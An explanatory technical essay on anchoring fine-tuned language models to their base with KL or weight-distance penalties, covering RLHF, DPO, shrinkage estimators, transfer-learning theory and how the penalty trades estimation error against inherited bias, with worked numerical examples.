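# Anchoring a Trained Model to Its Base: Statistical Benefit and Inherited Bias

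## What does it mean to anchor a trained model to its base?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), draws a token, appends it, and repeats until the answer y is complete. The probability of the whole answer, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action is called a policy, so the model is a policy whose actions are answers.

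Developers first train such a model to imitate an enormous body of text. This teaches it the statistics of language, but users want true or useful answers, a gap that *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls an objective mismatch. So developers tune the model further, using feedback about its answers.

Anchoring restrains this tuning. Before tuning the model, called the base model, developers save a frozen copy of it, called the reference model. They then subtract from the training objective a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. The penalty steadies learning when feedback is scarce or noisy, but it also keeps the new model close to the base model's errors.

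### From feedback to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual pipeline in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from that model, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward answers that score well.

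People compare answers because they are bad at grading them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that labelers had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. To turn comparisons into numbers, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

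If two answers have equal rewards, each is preferred 50% of the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer is preferred 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding the same constant to every answer's reward doesn't change them. The reward model is a neural network trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

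The choices are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on one summarization task. The reward learned from these choices is therefore a proxy for the true reward, which is what the developers care about. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an introductory book on the workflow, warns that published results in the field are also often noisy and hard to reproduce.

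In mathematics or programming, a checker can replace the reward model and assign a reward of 1 to a correct answer and 0 to an incorrect one. Dymetman (2026) studies this case in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*.

### Measuring the distance

The penalty needs a measure of how far one policy has moved from another, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Draw answers from the first policy, take for each the logarithm of the first policy's probability divided by the second's, and average. With π for the policy in training and π₀ for the reference,

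KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

Suppose only two answers exist, yes and no. The reference gives each 50%, and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.511 nats, so the divergence is a "distance" only in a loose sense, because it depends on the order of the policies.

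The penalty KL(π, π₀), known as reverse KL, averages over the trained policy's own answers. It is therefore large when the policy gives answers that the reference rarely gives, and small when the policy abandons answers that the reference often gives. For example, if the trained policy stops answering "no" altogether, reverse KL is only log 2, about 0.69, while forward KL, which swaps the two policies, is infinite. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both directions during reinforcement learning and reports that a stronger penalty drastically reduced reverse KL, while forward KL fell much more slowly.

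### The regularized objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, anchored training maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π₀),

where the expectation E runs over answers from π. With many prompts, the objective averages this over them. The penalty weight β works as an exchange rate: at β = 0.1, moving one more nat from the reference must bring in at least 0.1 of extra reward to be worthwhile. Its size means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's answers, then used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In other experiments they fixed a target divergence, 6 or 10 nats, and let β drift up or down by at most 2% per update to hit it. Conventions vary between papers. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which calls the reference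 the "anchor policy", multiplies the reward by 1 − β, so its β corresponds to β/(1 − β) in the formula above.

If the reward is known exactly and the policy can take any form, the maximum has a closed form. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Write the objective as a single sum and pull out −β: J(π) = −β Σ π(y) { log[π(y)/π₀(y)] − r(y)/β }.
2. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the term in braces equals log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].
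3. The denominator is positive but does not sum to 1 over the answers. Call its sum Z and define p(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, which is a proper set of probabilities. The term in braces becomes log[π(y)/p(y)] − log Z.
4. Summing gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, p).

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. So the unique maximizer is p, the regularized optimum, which is the reference probability times exp(reward/β), normalized.

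To illustrate the formula with an invented example, suppose someone asks what happens to swallowed chewing gum. The base model has a 70% chance of repeating the myth that gum stays in the stomach for seven years (reward 0), a 25% chance of giving a curt correct answer (reward 1), and a 5% chance of giving a correct answer with an explanation (reward 2).

| β | Myth | Curt, correct | Explained, correct | Expected reward | KL to reference |
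|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.35 | 0 |
| 10 | 67.5% | 26.6% | 5.9% | 0.38 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 38.9% | 21.1% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 8.4% | 91.2% | 1.91 | 2.54 |
| near 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 3.00 |

At β = 1, the weights before normalization are 0.70, 0.25 × e = 0.680 and 0.05 × e² = 0.369. They sum to Z = 1.749, and dividing each weight by Z gives the row. The myth remains the most likely answer even though it has the lowest reward.

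Z cancels when one compares two answers:

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

The base model is 14 times as likely to give the myth as the explained answer. A reward gap of 2 makes the explained answer more likely only if exp(2/β) exceeds 14, which requires β below about 0.76. The same exponential applies to errors in the reward. If the reward model's estimate of the gap is off by 0.5, the odds are off by a factor of 1.6 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.25.

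When two answers have equal reward, the exponential is 1, so their odds stay the same as in the base for any β. Dymetman gives an example with five answers, three of them correct, where the base assigns the correct ones 10%, 22% and 18%. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model conditioned on being correct, which assigns them 20%, 44% and 36%.

The penalty may protect very little variety. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) rewrites the negative KL divergence as the policy's entropy (its spread over answers) plus the average log-probability that the reference gives those answers. It concludes that the optimum keeps some probability on every answer the reference can produce, and so cannot collapse. This is correct but weak, because a probability as small as 0.4% would satisfy it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement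 Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that at a penalty weight such as 0.001 the optimum is effectively a single answer. At that weight, by the odds formula, a reward gap of 0.01 between two answers would multiply the odds in favor of the higher-reward one by about 22,000.

Real training only approximates the optimum. A neural network cannot represent every policy, and step 4 implies that the best one it can represent is the one with the smallest KL divergence to p. Training may also stop before reaching that policy. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the highest reward possible at each KL divergence from the base. After two million sampled continuations, their policy fell well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap.

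### The reference as a prior

The formula for p has the same form as Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this is the right way to understand it. If we shift the rewards so that none is above zero, we can read exp(r(y)) as the probability that answer y is acceptable. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each answer, given that it is acceptable, as π₀(y) exp(r(y)) divided by a constant. This is the regularized optimum at β = 1, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Other values of β give the evidence more or less weight. In the chewing-gum example, the shifted rewards are −2, −1 and 0, the probabilities of being acceptable are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and the result matches the row for β = 1.

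On this reading, the penalty is part of the goal. Korbak and colleagues observe that plain reward maximization puts all probability on the top-scoring answer, even with a perfect reward and perfect search. They think this is wrong for a language model, which should produce a range of answers, though they grant that one could argue for caring only about the best output in translation or summarization.

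*When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) works out a case where the pull toward the prior is easy to see. The reference is a bell curve or a mixture of bell curves, and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target. When the reference is a single bell curve, the optimum is also a bell curve, centered on a weighted average of the reference's center and the target. If the reference has center 0 and variance 1 and the target is 4, the optimum is centered at 2 when β = 2 and at 3.2 when β = 0.5. Statisticians call a pull toward a value fixed beforehand "shrinkage."

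In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the prior counts for less with each observation. The analogy with anchoring is limited here, because more comparisons make r more accurate but do not make r/β any larger. Unless someone lowers β as the data grow, the reference keeps the same weight after a million labels as after a thousand. The Bayesian reading also does not settle what β should be; Korbak and colleagues concede that it gives limited guidance on such choices.

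### Direct preference optimization

The closed form also allows training without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues take logarithms of the formula for p and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log[p(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z.

Every policy is thus the optimum for some reward, namely β times its log-ratio to the reference, up to a constant. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Only differences of reward enter there, so the awkward term log Z drops out. For a pair in which people preferred y₁ to y₂, the loss is

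−log σ( β log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] ).

Minimizing the DPO loss over the recorded pairs is ordinary classification and requires no sampling from the policy during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for standard reinforcement learning.

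The anchor is still in the loss, inside the two ratios. At the start, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted preference is 50%. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves the probability of the other. At β = 1 the predicted preference rises to 80%, but at β = 0.1 it rises only to 53%. With a small β, the policy has to move much further from the reference to reach the same predicted preference.

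Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, note two weaknesses of this implicit anchor. First, the KL constraint holds only at the optimum and does not restrain the policy before it gets there. They say this is why DPO overfits more easily than reinforcement learning with an explicit penalty. Second, the implied reward is undefined when the reference model gives an answer zero probability, and unreliable when that probability is small.

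### Where the penalty came from

Dymetman traces the objective to work on optimal control by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, brought KL control to models that generate sequences. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, kept a fixed copy as the prior policy, and tuned a second network on rewards for following rules of music theory. They did the same for molecules written as strings of characters, with rewards for properties such as ease of synthesis. They kept both the prior and the rewards because they considered hand-written rewards incomplete and data biased.

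Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to training on human feedback, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. After the model was tuned on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred its story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for vividness. The penalty was partly a way to specify the task, because labelers judged style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They also wanted it to keep the model producing the kinds of answers that the reward model had scored accurately.

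The other main form of anchoring applies to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It penalizes the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones instead of comparing probabilities of answers.

In either form, choosing an anchor means trading off two kinds of loss. Estimation error arises because developers learn the reward from a finite number of noisy judgments, so a policy free to follow every apparent difference in reward will follow some that are only noise. An anchor limits this error. Inherited bias is the departure from the true goal that remains even when the reward is known perfectly, because training targets a compromise between the reward and the reference. In the chewing-gum example, this bias is the share of answers that still repeat the myth, and more labels cannot remove it while β and the reference stay fixed.

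## Why does pulling an estimate toward a prior guess reduce error?

An anchor reduces estimation error but introduces some inherited bias. A few lines of algebra show this trade-off for a single unknown number, and the same algebra applies separately to each direction in a neural network's weight space.

### One unknown number

Suppose someone wants to know a number μ, for instance the average score that people would give a certain answer, and collects n independent ratings. Each rating equals μ plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². The plain average of the ratings has an expected squared error of σ²/n. Suppose also that the person had a guess beforehand, and that this guess, the anchor, lies at distance δ from μ. The anchored estimate gives weight w to the guess and 1 − w to the average:

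estimate = (1 − w) × average + w × guess.

Its error is (1 − w) times the error of the average plus w times the error of the guess. Squaring this produces a cross term, which vanishes in expectation because the average's error has mean zero. That leaves

expected squared error = (1 − w)²σ²/n + w²δ².

The first term is estimation error, which shrinks as ratings accumulate. The second is inherited bias, and n does not appear in it.

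Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight,

w* = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + δ²),

and an error of (σ²/n)δ² / (σ²/n + δ²). For any finite δ this is smaller than σ²/n, so a guess with the right weight always helps, however bad it is. The catch is that the right weight depends on δ, and anyone who knew δ would already know μ up to a sign.

In practice, people fix the weight without knowing δ. Anchoring then beats the plain average only if

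δ² < (σ²/n)(2 − w)/w.

Here are some cases with σ² = 1.

| Ratings (n) | Distance (δ) | Error of plain average | Error at w = 0.8 | Best weight | Error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.034 |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.0064 | 0.04 | 0.00038 |

With 25 ratings and a guess that is off by 0.1, putting a weight of 0.8 on the guess cuts the mean squared error to a fifth of the plain average's. If the guess is off by 0.5, the same weight makes the error four times the plain average's. With 2,500 ratings, even a guess that is off by only 0.1 makes the error 16 times as large. At this weight, anchoring reduces error only if the guess is off by less than 0.245 with 25 ratings, or less than 0.0245 with 2,500.

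The best weight also equals k/(n + k), where k = σ²/δ², so the guess counts as much as k extra ratings. A guess that is off by 0.1 counts as 100 ratings, and one that is off by 0.5 counts as four. Because k does not depend on n, the best weight shrinks as real ratings accumulate. The pull from a KL penalty with a constant β does not shrink this way, so it resembles a constant w rather than a constant k.

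### Many unknown numbers: the James–Stein estimator

When several numbers are unknown, the data show roughly how far the anchor is from their true values. In 1956 the statistician Charles Stein proved that when three or more means are unknown, the raw observations are not the best estimates of them. In 1961 he and Willard James published a simple formula that gives better estimates.

Let θ₁, …, θₚ be the unknown numbers, and let X₁, …, Xₚ be one observation of each, with independent Gaussian noise of known variance s². (If each observation is an average of n ratings, s² is σ²/n.) Pick any point a = (a₁, …, aₚ) as the anchor. The James–Stein estimate is

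a + [1 − (p − 2)s² / ‖X − a‖²] (X − a),

where ‖X − a‖² is the sum of the squared differences between observations and anchor.

The formula follows the same logic as the one-number case. If the squared distance ‖θ − a‖² were known, the best common weight on the anchor would be ps² / (ps² + ‖θ − a‖²). The denominator is the expected value of ‖X − a‖², so James and Stein replaced it with the observed value. They also used p − 2 instead of p in the numerator to account for using the same noisy observations for both the estimate and the weight.

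The proof that this works rests on an identity for Gaussian noise: the expected product of the noise and a function of X equals s² times the function's average slope. Applied to the estimator's squared error, it gives

total expected squared error = ps² − (p − 2)²s⁴ E[1/‖X − a‖²].

The raw observations have an expected total error of ps². The estimator's expected total error is ps² minus a term that is positive when p is three or more. The estimator therefore has lower expected error than the raw observations, wherever the truth and the anchor lie.

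The James–Stein estimate reduces error more when the anchor is closer to the truth. With ten unknown numbers and s² = 1, the raw estimates have a total expected squared error of 10. If the anchor is exactly right, the James–Stein total is 2. If the anchor's squared distance to the truth is 10, the total is 6.2, compared with 5 if that distance were known and the best weight used. At a squared distance of 1,000, the total is 9.94, so the anchor has almost no effect.

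The guarantee covers only the total error. Suppose nine of the ten numbers equal the anchor and the tenth is 5 units away. Pulling the estimates toward the anchor reduces the total error from 10 to 8.0 and the error of each of the nine from 1 to 0.59, but it raises the error of the tenth from 1 to 2.7. By analogy, anchoring to a base model that is sound on most topics could make a tuned model better on average but worse on the few topics where the base is badly wrong.

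The Gaussian assumption also matters, because the identity in the proof depends on it. Later statisticians extended the result to many other kinds of noise, but often proved only that a better estimator exists, without giving a formula for it. Human preference labels, which are choices between two answers, are far from Gaussian.

The James–Stein estimator sets the strength of its pull toward the anchor from the data. When the observations lie far from the anchor, ‖X − a‖² is large and the pull weakens, which is why a bad anchor does not increase the total expected error. In a training run with β fixed in advance, the penalty's weight does not adjust in this way, so the theorem does not show that a KL penalty is safe.

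### Anchoring the weights of a network

A neural network has millions or billions of weights, and a small dataset constrains some combinations of them much more than others. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, studied the squared-distance penalty on weights under the name L²-SP, for "starting point". If J(v) is the loss on the new task for weights v, and v⁰ are the pretrained weights, training minimizes

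J(v) + (α/2)‖v − v⁰‖².

The usual alternative, weight decay, is the same penalty with zero in place of v⁰. Li and colleagues objected that it is inconsistent to start from pretrained weights and then pull the network toward zero.

To see what the penalty does, approximate J near its minimum v* by a quadratic bowl. Along each axis i of the bowl, the loss has a curvature λᵢ, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from v*. Setting the derivative of the penalized loss to zero along that axis gives λᵢ(vᵢ − v*ᵢ) + α(vᵢ − v⁰ᵢ) = 0, and therefore

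vᵢ = [λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)] v*ᵢ + [α/(λᵢ + α)] v⁰ᵢ.

This is the mixture from the one-number case, with a separate weight on the anchor for each direction. With α = 1, the network moves 99% of the way from the base's value to the value that best fits the new data in a direction of curvature 99, but only about 1% of the way in a direction of curvature 0.01. So it stays close to the base's values, including any that are wrong, in directions where the new data are uninformative.

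More data weaken the pull if J is the sum of the losses on all examples, because every curvature then grows with the number of examples. If J is the average loss, the curvatures approach fixed values as data are added, and so does the pull.

Li and colleagues tested the penalty on image classifiers. They took networks pretrained on one of two large image collections and fine-tuned them on smaller datasets, always starting from the pretrained weights, so only the penalty's anchor differed. Pulling toward the pretrained weights instead of toward zero raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes and from 81.4% to 85.1% on dog breeds. On a third dataset, the gain was 2.0 percentage points with 30 training images per category and 1.1 points with 60, which fits the prediction that an anchor matters less as data grow. The researchers chose α by cross-validation, trying several values and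 keeping the one that did best on held-out images, so the results are little evidence of how well an untuned pull would work.

The anchored networks also lost less accuracy on the original task. After tuning on indoor scenes, that accuracy had dropped by 24.1 points with the pull toward zero and by 5.3 points with L²-SP.

L²-SP and the KL penalty are related. For small changes, the KL divergence is approximately half the squared change in the weights, with each direction scaled by how strongly it affects the output probabilities. This scaling is called the Fisher information. A KL penalty therefore barely penalizes changes to weights that hardly affect the network's answers. Li and colleagues tried a simplified version of Fisher scaling and found that it didn't improve results on the new tasks, though it reduced forgetting slightly further.

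### When a good starting model speeds up learning

An anchor can also change how fast error falls as examples accumulate. Theorists study this effect in *hypothesis transfer*, where the learner receives a model trained on an earlier task, called the source model, but not the data used to train it. A common method, *biased regularization*, penalizes squared distance from the source model's coefficients. L²-SP applies the same idea to deep networks.

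Biased regularization also amounts to learning a correction to the source model. The new coefficients are the source's coefficients plus a correction, and the penalty applies only to the size of that correction. The learner therefore fits whatever the source model got wrong, with a preference for small changes. If the source model is nearly right, only a small correction is left to learn.

Kuzborskij and Orabona (2018), in *Fast Rates by Transferring from Auxiliary Hypotheses*, turned this into a bound. Let R be the source model's average loss on the new task. For a fixed penalty strength and up to constants, the gap between the tuned model's loss on new cases and its loss on the n training examples is at most about

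√(R/n) + 1/n.

If the source model is useless, R is a constant and the gap shrinks at the usual slow rate, 1/√n. If R is small, the second term dominates until n reaches about 1/R, so the gap first shrinks at the fast rate, 1/n. With R = 0.01, this fast phase lasts for about 100 examples. After that, the rate is 1/√n again, but multiplied by √R = 0.1. If R is exactly zero, the gap is also zero, because the best correction is then zero.

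Noise limits this benefit. With squared loss and noisy labels, even a perfect source model has a loss equal to the noise variance. If that variance is 0.25, the fast phase ends after about four examples, up to constants. Kuzborskij and Orabona acknowledge that squared loss can realistically be zero only without noise, but they point out that other losses can reach zero when the source classifies every example correctly. Fast rates for KL-penalized policies come instead from the curvature of the KL penalty.

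A bad source can do harm even when the bound gives the usual rate, because the bound covers only the gap between training loss and true loss. A strong pull toward a bad source can keep that gap small while raising both losses. In a second theorem, Kuzborskij and Orabona compare the tuned model with the best model in a limited neighborhood of the source, and use a penalty that weakens as n grows. A good source again gives a rate of 1/n, but if the source is far from the truth, the best model in its neighborhood may be poor.

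Aghbalou and Staerman (2023), in *Hypothesis Transfer Learning with Surrogate Classification Losses*, reached similar conclusions for classification. Their analysis covers the logistic loss, which developers also use to fit Bradley–Terry reward models. They asked how much removing one training example changes the tuned model's loss on average. Without a source model, the standard answer is of order 1/(αn), where α is again the penalty strength. With a source model, they multiply this by a factor that goes to zero as the source's error on the new task does. A source model that already fits the new task well needs only a small correction, so no single noisy label can move it far.

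### Negative transfer

Starting from a pretrained model sometimes gives a worse result than training from scratch. Researchers call this *negative transfer*, and in linear models they can say exactly when it happens.

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, analyzed deep linear networks, which have several layers but compute only linear functions. In their setting, the source task and the new task each have a true coefficient vector of length 1, with an angle θ between them. The network first learns the source task perfectly and then trains on n examples of the new task, whose inputs have d dimensions. There is no explicit penalty, so the only anchor is the starting point. For n up to d, they proved that

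error after pretraining − error from scratch = (1 − n/d)(1 − 2 cos θ).

Pretraining lowers the error if cos θ exceeds 1/2, which means an angle below 60 degrees, and raises it if cos θ is smaller. The n examples determine the coefficients in n of the d directions, and the network keeps its starting values in the remaining fraction, 1 − n/d. A start at zero is a squared distance of 1 from the target, and a start at the source solution is a squared distance of 2 − 2 cos θ from it, so pretraining changes the error by (1 − n/d)(1 − 2 cos θ). With half as many examples as dimensions, pretraining lowers the error by 0.4 if cos θ = 0.9 and raises it by 0.3 if cos θ = 0.2. Once n exceeds d, the data determine every coefficient and the starting point no longer matters.

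Freezing part of the network ties the model much more tightly to its base. Tahir and colleagues also considered training only the last layer. After pretraining, the frozen layers could represent only the source direction, so an error of sin² θ remained even with unlimited data. At 60 degrees, that error is 0.75, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero. Adding a penalty on the size of the last layer increased the error.

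Hedges (2025), in *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal*, found the matching condition for an explicit L²-SP penalty. The setting is ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on squared coefficients, and the inputs vary equally in all directions. Let s be the true coefficients of the source task and t those of the new task. In the limit of a very weak penalty, with fewer examples than dimensions, a pull toward the source model beats an equal pull toward zero if and only if

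2 s·t > ‖s‖² + (a term for noise in the source data).

Without noise, this rearranges to ‖t − s‖² < ‖t‖², so the pretrained model is the better anchor exactly when it is closer to the truth than zero is. For vectors of equal length, the condition again becomes cos θ > 1/2. Source noise raises this threshold. For vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions, with 500 source examples and a noise variance of 0.25, it is about 0.75.

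The condition in Hedges does not depend on the number of examples from the new task, so if transfer helps with 10, it also helps with 10,000. This is consistent with the one-number calculation, where a fixed pull became harmful as data grew, because the two results make different comparisons. Hedges compares two anchors at equal strength, and the better anchor stays better however much data arrives. The one-number calculation compares an anchor with none, and whether the anchor helps depends on the amount of data. For a language model, "closer than zero" is an easy test to pass, since few people would want to tune an untrained network on a few thousand comparisons. Deciding how strong the pull should be is harder.

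A similar condition holds when each method uses its own best penalty. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (Boharon and Dar, 2026) compares transfer with optimally tuned ridge regression. It shows that, with one pretrained model and a simple relation between the tasks, transfer helps if the squared difference between the tasks' coefficients, plus a term for source noise, is less than the expected squared size of the true coefficients.

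These results also hold when errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are common. *Transfer Learning for Moderate-Dimensional Ridge-Regularized Robust Linear Regression* (2026) allows such errors, and its theory and simulations still show negative transfer when the source is not informative enough. It calls for tests to determine when users should fit the new data alone.

One remedy is to use the pretrained model as an input instead of an anchor. In *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025) froze the pretrained features, trained a second network beside them, and combined the two. If the old features are useless, the combined model can ignore them. They proved that, as the sample grows, error falls at least as fast as it would when training from scratch, up to logarithmic factors, and faster if the old features leave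 little to explain. The guarantee covers only the rate, so at a given sample size the method's error could still be larger by a constant factor. Under a KL penalty, the policy can't ignore the reference in the same way, because any departure from it increases the penalty.

### What the pretrained model hands on

Several results from 2026 look more closely at what a linear model inherits. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied a task where only a few of many possible features matter. Pretraining has already picked out some of them. Without noise, the number of examples needed to recover the truth is, up to a constant,

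relevant features + false inherited features + (features still to learn) × log(all features).

A feature inherited with the wrong sign counts as one the network still has to learn. Suppose 100 out of a million features matter. If pretraining found none of them, the formula gives about 1,480. If it found 90 with the right signs and picked up no irrelevant features, the formula gives about 240. The number falls because the network no longer has to find those 90 among a million candidates, though it still has to estimate their coefficients.

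Pulling an estimate toward a prior guess can also preserve the guess's false features. Gradient training from the pretrained weights favors keeping the signs of inherited features and has no tendency to remove false ones. With noisy data, training has to stop early to avoid fitting the noise. Declèves and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, stopping at the right moment recovers every true feature and adds no new false ones. Inherited false features may remain, however, and Declèves and colleagues note that a larger sample does not in general remove them. An explicit penalty that is reduced but nonzero for inherited features does remove them.

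Using more anchors does not necessarily help either. Boharon and Dar penalized the distance to several pretrained models. When each of those models had fewer training examples than coefficients, its coefficients came out too small on average. With 250 examples and 1,000 coefficients, for instance, they averaged a quarter of their true size. Averaging over many such models cancels their independent errors but leaves this shared one, so even an unlimited number of models did not bring the error down to the noise floor. In the simplest case, rescaling the models to undo the shrinkage did bring the error down to that floor. If several candidate anchors come from similar data and training, they probably share their worst errors.

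The model that performs best on its original task is also not always the best anchor. When the source and target tasks point in similar but not identical directions, the source model is typically too large along the shared direction. Hedges showed that the source model should then be trained with a stronger penalty than is best for its own task. The same was true of small neural networks on image and text classification.

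Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli (2026), in *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, asked when anchoring improves the rate of learning and not just its constant factor. They assumed that both tasks have the same true coefficients, so the anchor is a noisy estimate of the right target. The tasks differ in their inputs, which vary a lot in some directions and progressively less in others. Combining the datasets gives a better rate than either one alone only if the variation falls off much more steeply in the target inputs than in the source inputs, and the source dataset is smaller than the target dataset, but not too much smaller. The source data then fill in directions that the target data barely cover. In one case that fits their formulas, error falls like n^(−0.80) with the target data alone, n^(−0.90) with the source data alone and n^(−0.93) with both, where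 n is the number of target examples.

Ridge regression anchored to the source model reaches this best rate if both penalties are well tuned. The right penalty for the source model depends only on the source data, so one pretrained model can be used for many targets. In Hedges's setting, where the true coefficients differ, that penalty depends on how well the tasks align. Outside this regime, one of the two datasets alone gives the best possible rate, and anchoring can improve only the constant factor.

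### How far linear theory reaches

A language model is not linear in its weights, but it may behave almost linearly during light tuning. The linear approximation starts with the base model's output and adds, for each weight, the change in that weight times the output's initial sensitivity to it. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) showed that an L² pull toward the pretrained weights helps keep this approximation accurate. Under squared loss, their bound on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to training time without the pull, but levels off with it. They note that earlier experiments without the pull had found cases where language-model tuning was not close to linear.

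In their experiments on language models, too strong a penalty worsened performance on the new task. Their theory also gives a penalty strength above which the approximation bound holds throughout training, and that strength is proportional to the base model's initial error. Linear theory is therefore least reliable for bases that fit the new task poorly, where bias matters most, because keeping the theory valid requires a stronger pull while the one-number calculation calls for a weaker one.

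Small tests on nonlinear networks are encouraging. Tahir and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and removed some of the needed features from the source task. Freezing the pretrained features and retraining only the output layer became harmful at roughly the number of examples that the linear analysis predicts, and the agreement was better for larger datasets. They caution that linear networks cannot capture effects that depend on depth.

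Reinforcement learning on a language model also differs from regression because the policy generates its own training answers instead of learning from a fixed set of examples, and the mix of answers changes as the policy changes. The anchor therefore affects which answers the policy learns from as well as how it weighs them, and none of the regression results above account for the effect on the data.

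## Why can a KL penalty cut the number of samples needed?

A reward learned from n noisy ratings has an error of order 1/√n. If developers train a policy only to pick the answer with the highest estimated reward, it can fall short of the best possible reward by an amount of the same order, which is the slow rate. If they add a KL penalty and count it as part of the goal, the shortfall is proportional to the square of the error, so it shrinks like 1/n, the fast rate. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth then takes 10 times as many ratings instead of 100 times.

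### Why the best answer is slow to find

Suppose the true rewards of two answers differ by g, and the estimate of this difference has Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. Picking the answer with the higher estimated reward then gives the worse answer with probability Φ(−g/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Each mistake loses g in reward, so the expected loss is g Φ(−g/s). This loss is small when g is much larger than s, because mistakes are rare, and also when g is much smaller than s, because each mistake loses little. It peaks at about 0.17s, when g is about 0.75s. Since s shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, this worst-case loss does too.

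The slow rate is an upper bound on the loss that holds for every gap g, however small. For any fixed g, the loss eventually falls exponentially with n, because the noise becomes small compared with g and mistakes become very rare. But for every n, there is some gap too small for n ratings to detect reliably, yet large enough that the loss is still about 1/√n.

Plain reward maximization puts all probability on the top-scoring answer, so when two answers are nearly tied, a small error in the reward can move all the probability from one to the other.

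### Why the penalty makes the loss quadratic

With the penalty, a small error in the reward moves the policy only a little. By the formula J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, p), derived earlier, a policy π falls short of the regularized optimum p by

J(p) − J(π) = β KL(π, p).

This is the divergence from the policy to the optimum, not to the reference. At β = 0.1, a policy 0.1 nats from the optimum has a shortfall of 0.01.

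Suppose developers have only a learned reward r + Δ, where Δ(y) is its error on answer y, and they optimize this reward exactly to get a policy q.

1. By the closed form, q(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp((r(y) + Δ(y))/β), which is proportional to p(y) exp(Δ(y)/β). The learned policy is the true optimum with its odds distorted by the error.
2. Taking the logarithm of q/p and averaging over q gives KL(q, p) = E_q[Δ]/β − log E_p[exp(Δ/β)].
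3. If Δ is small compared with β, then E_q[Δ] ≈ m + Var(Δ)/β, and the logarithm is about m/β + Var(Δ)/(2β²). Here m and Var(Δ) are the mean and variance of the error over answers drawn from p.
4. The means cancel, leaving KL(q, p) ≈ Var(Δ)/(2β²). Multiplying by β gives

shortfall ≈ Var(Δ)/(2β).

An error that is the same for every answer causes no shortfall. Doubling β halves the distortion of the log-odds, which cuts the divergence to a quarter. Each nat of divergence then adds twice as much to the shortfall, so the shortfall halves overall.

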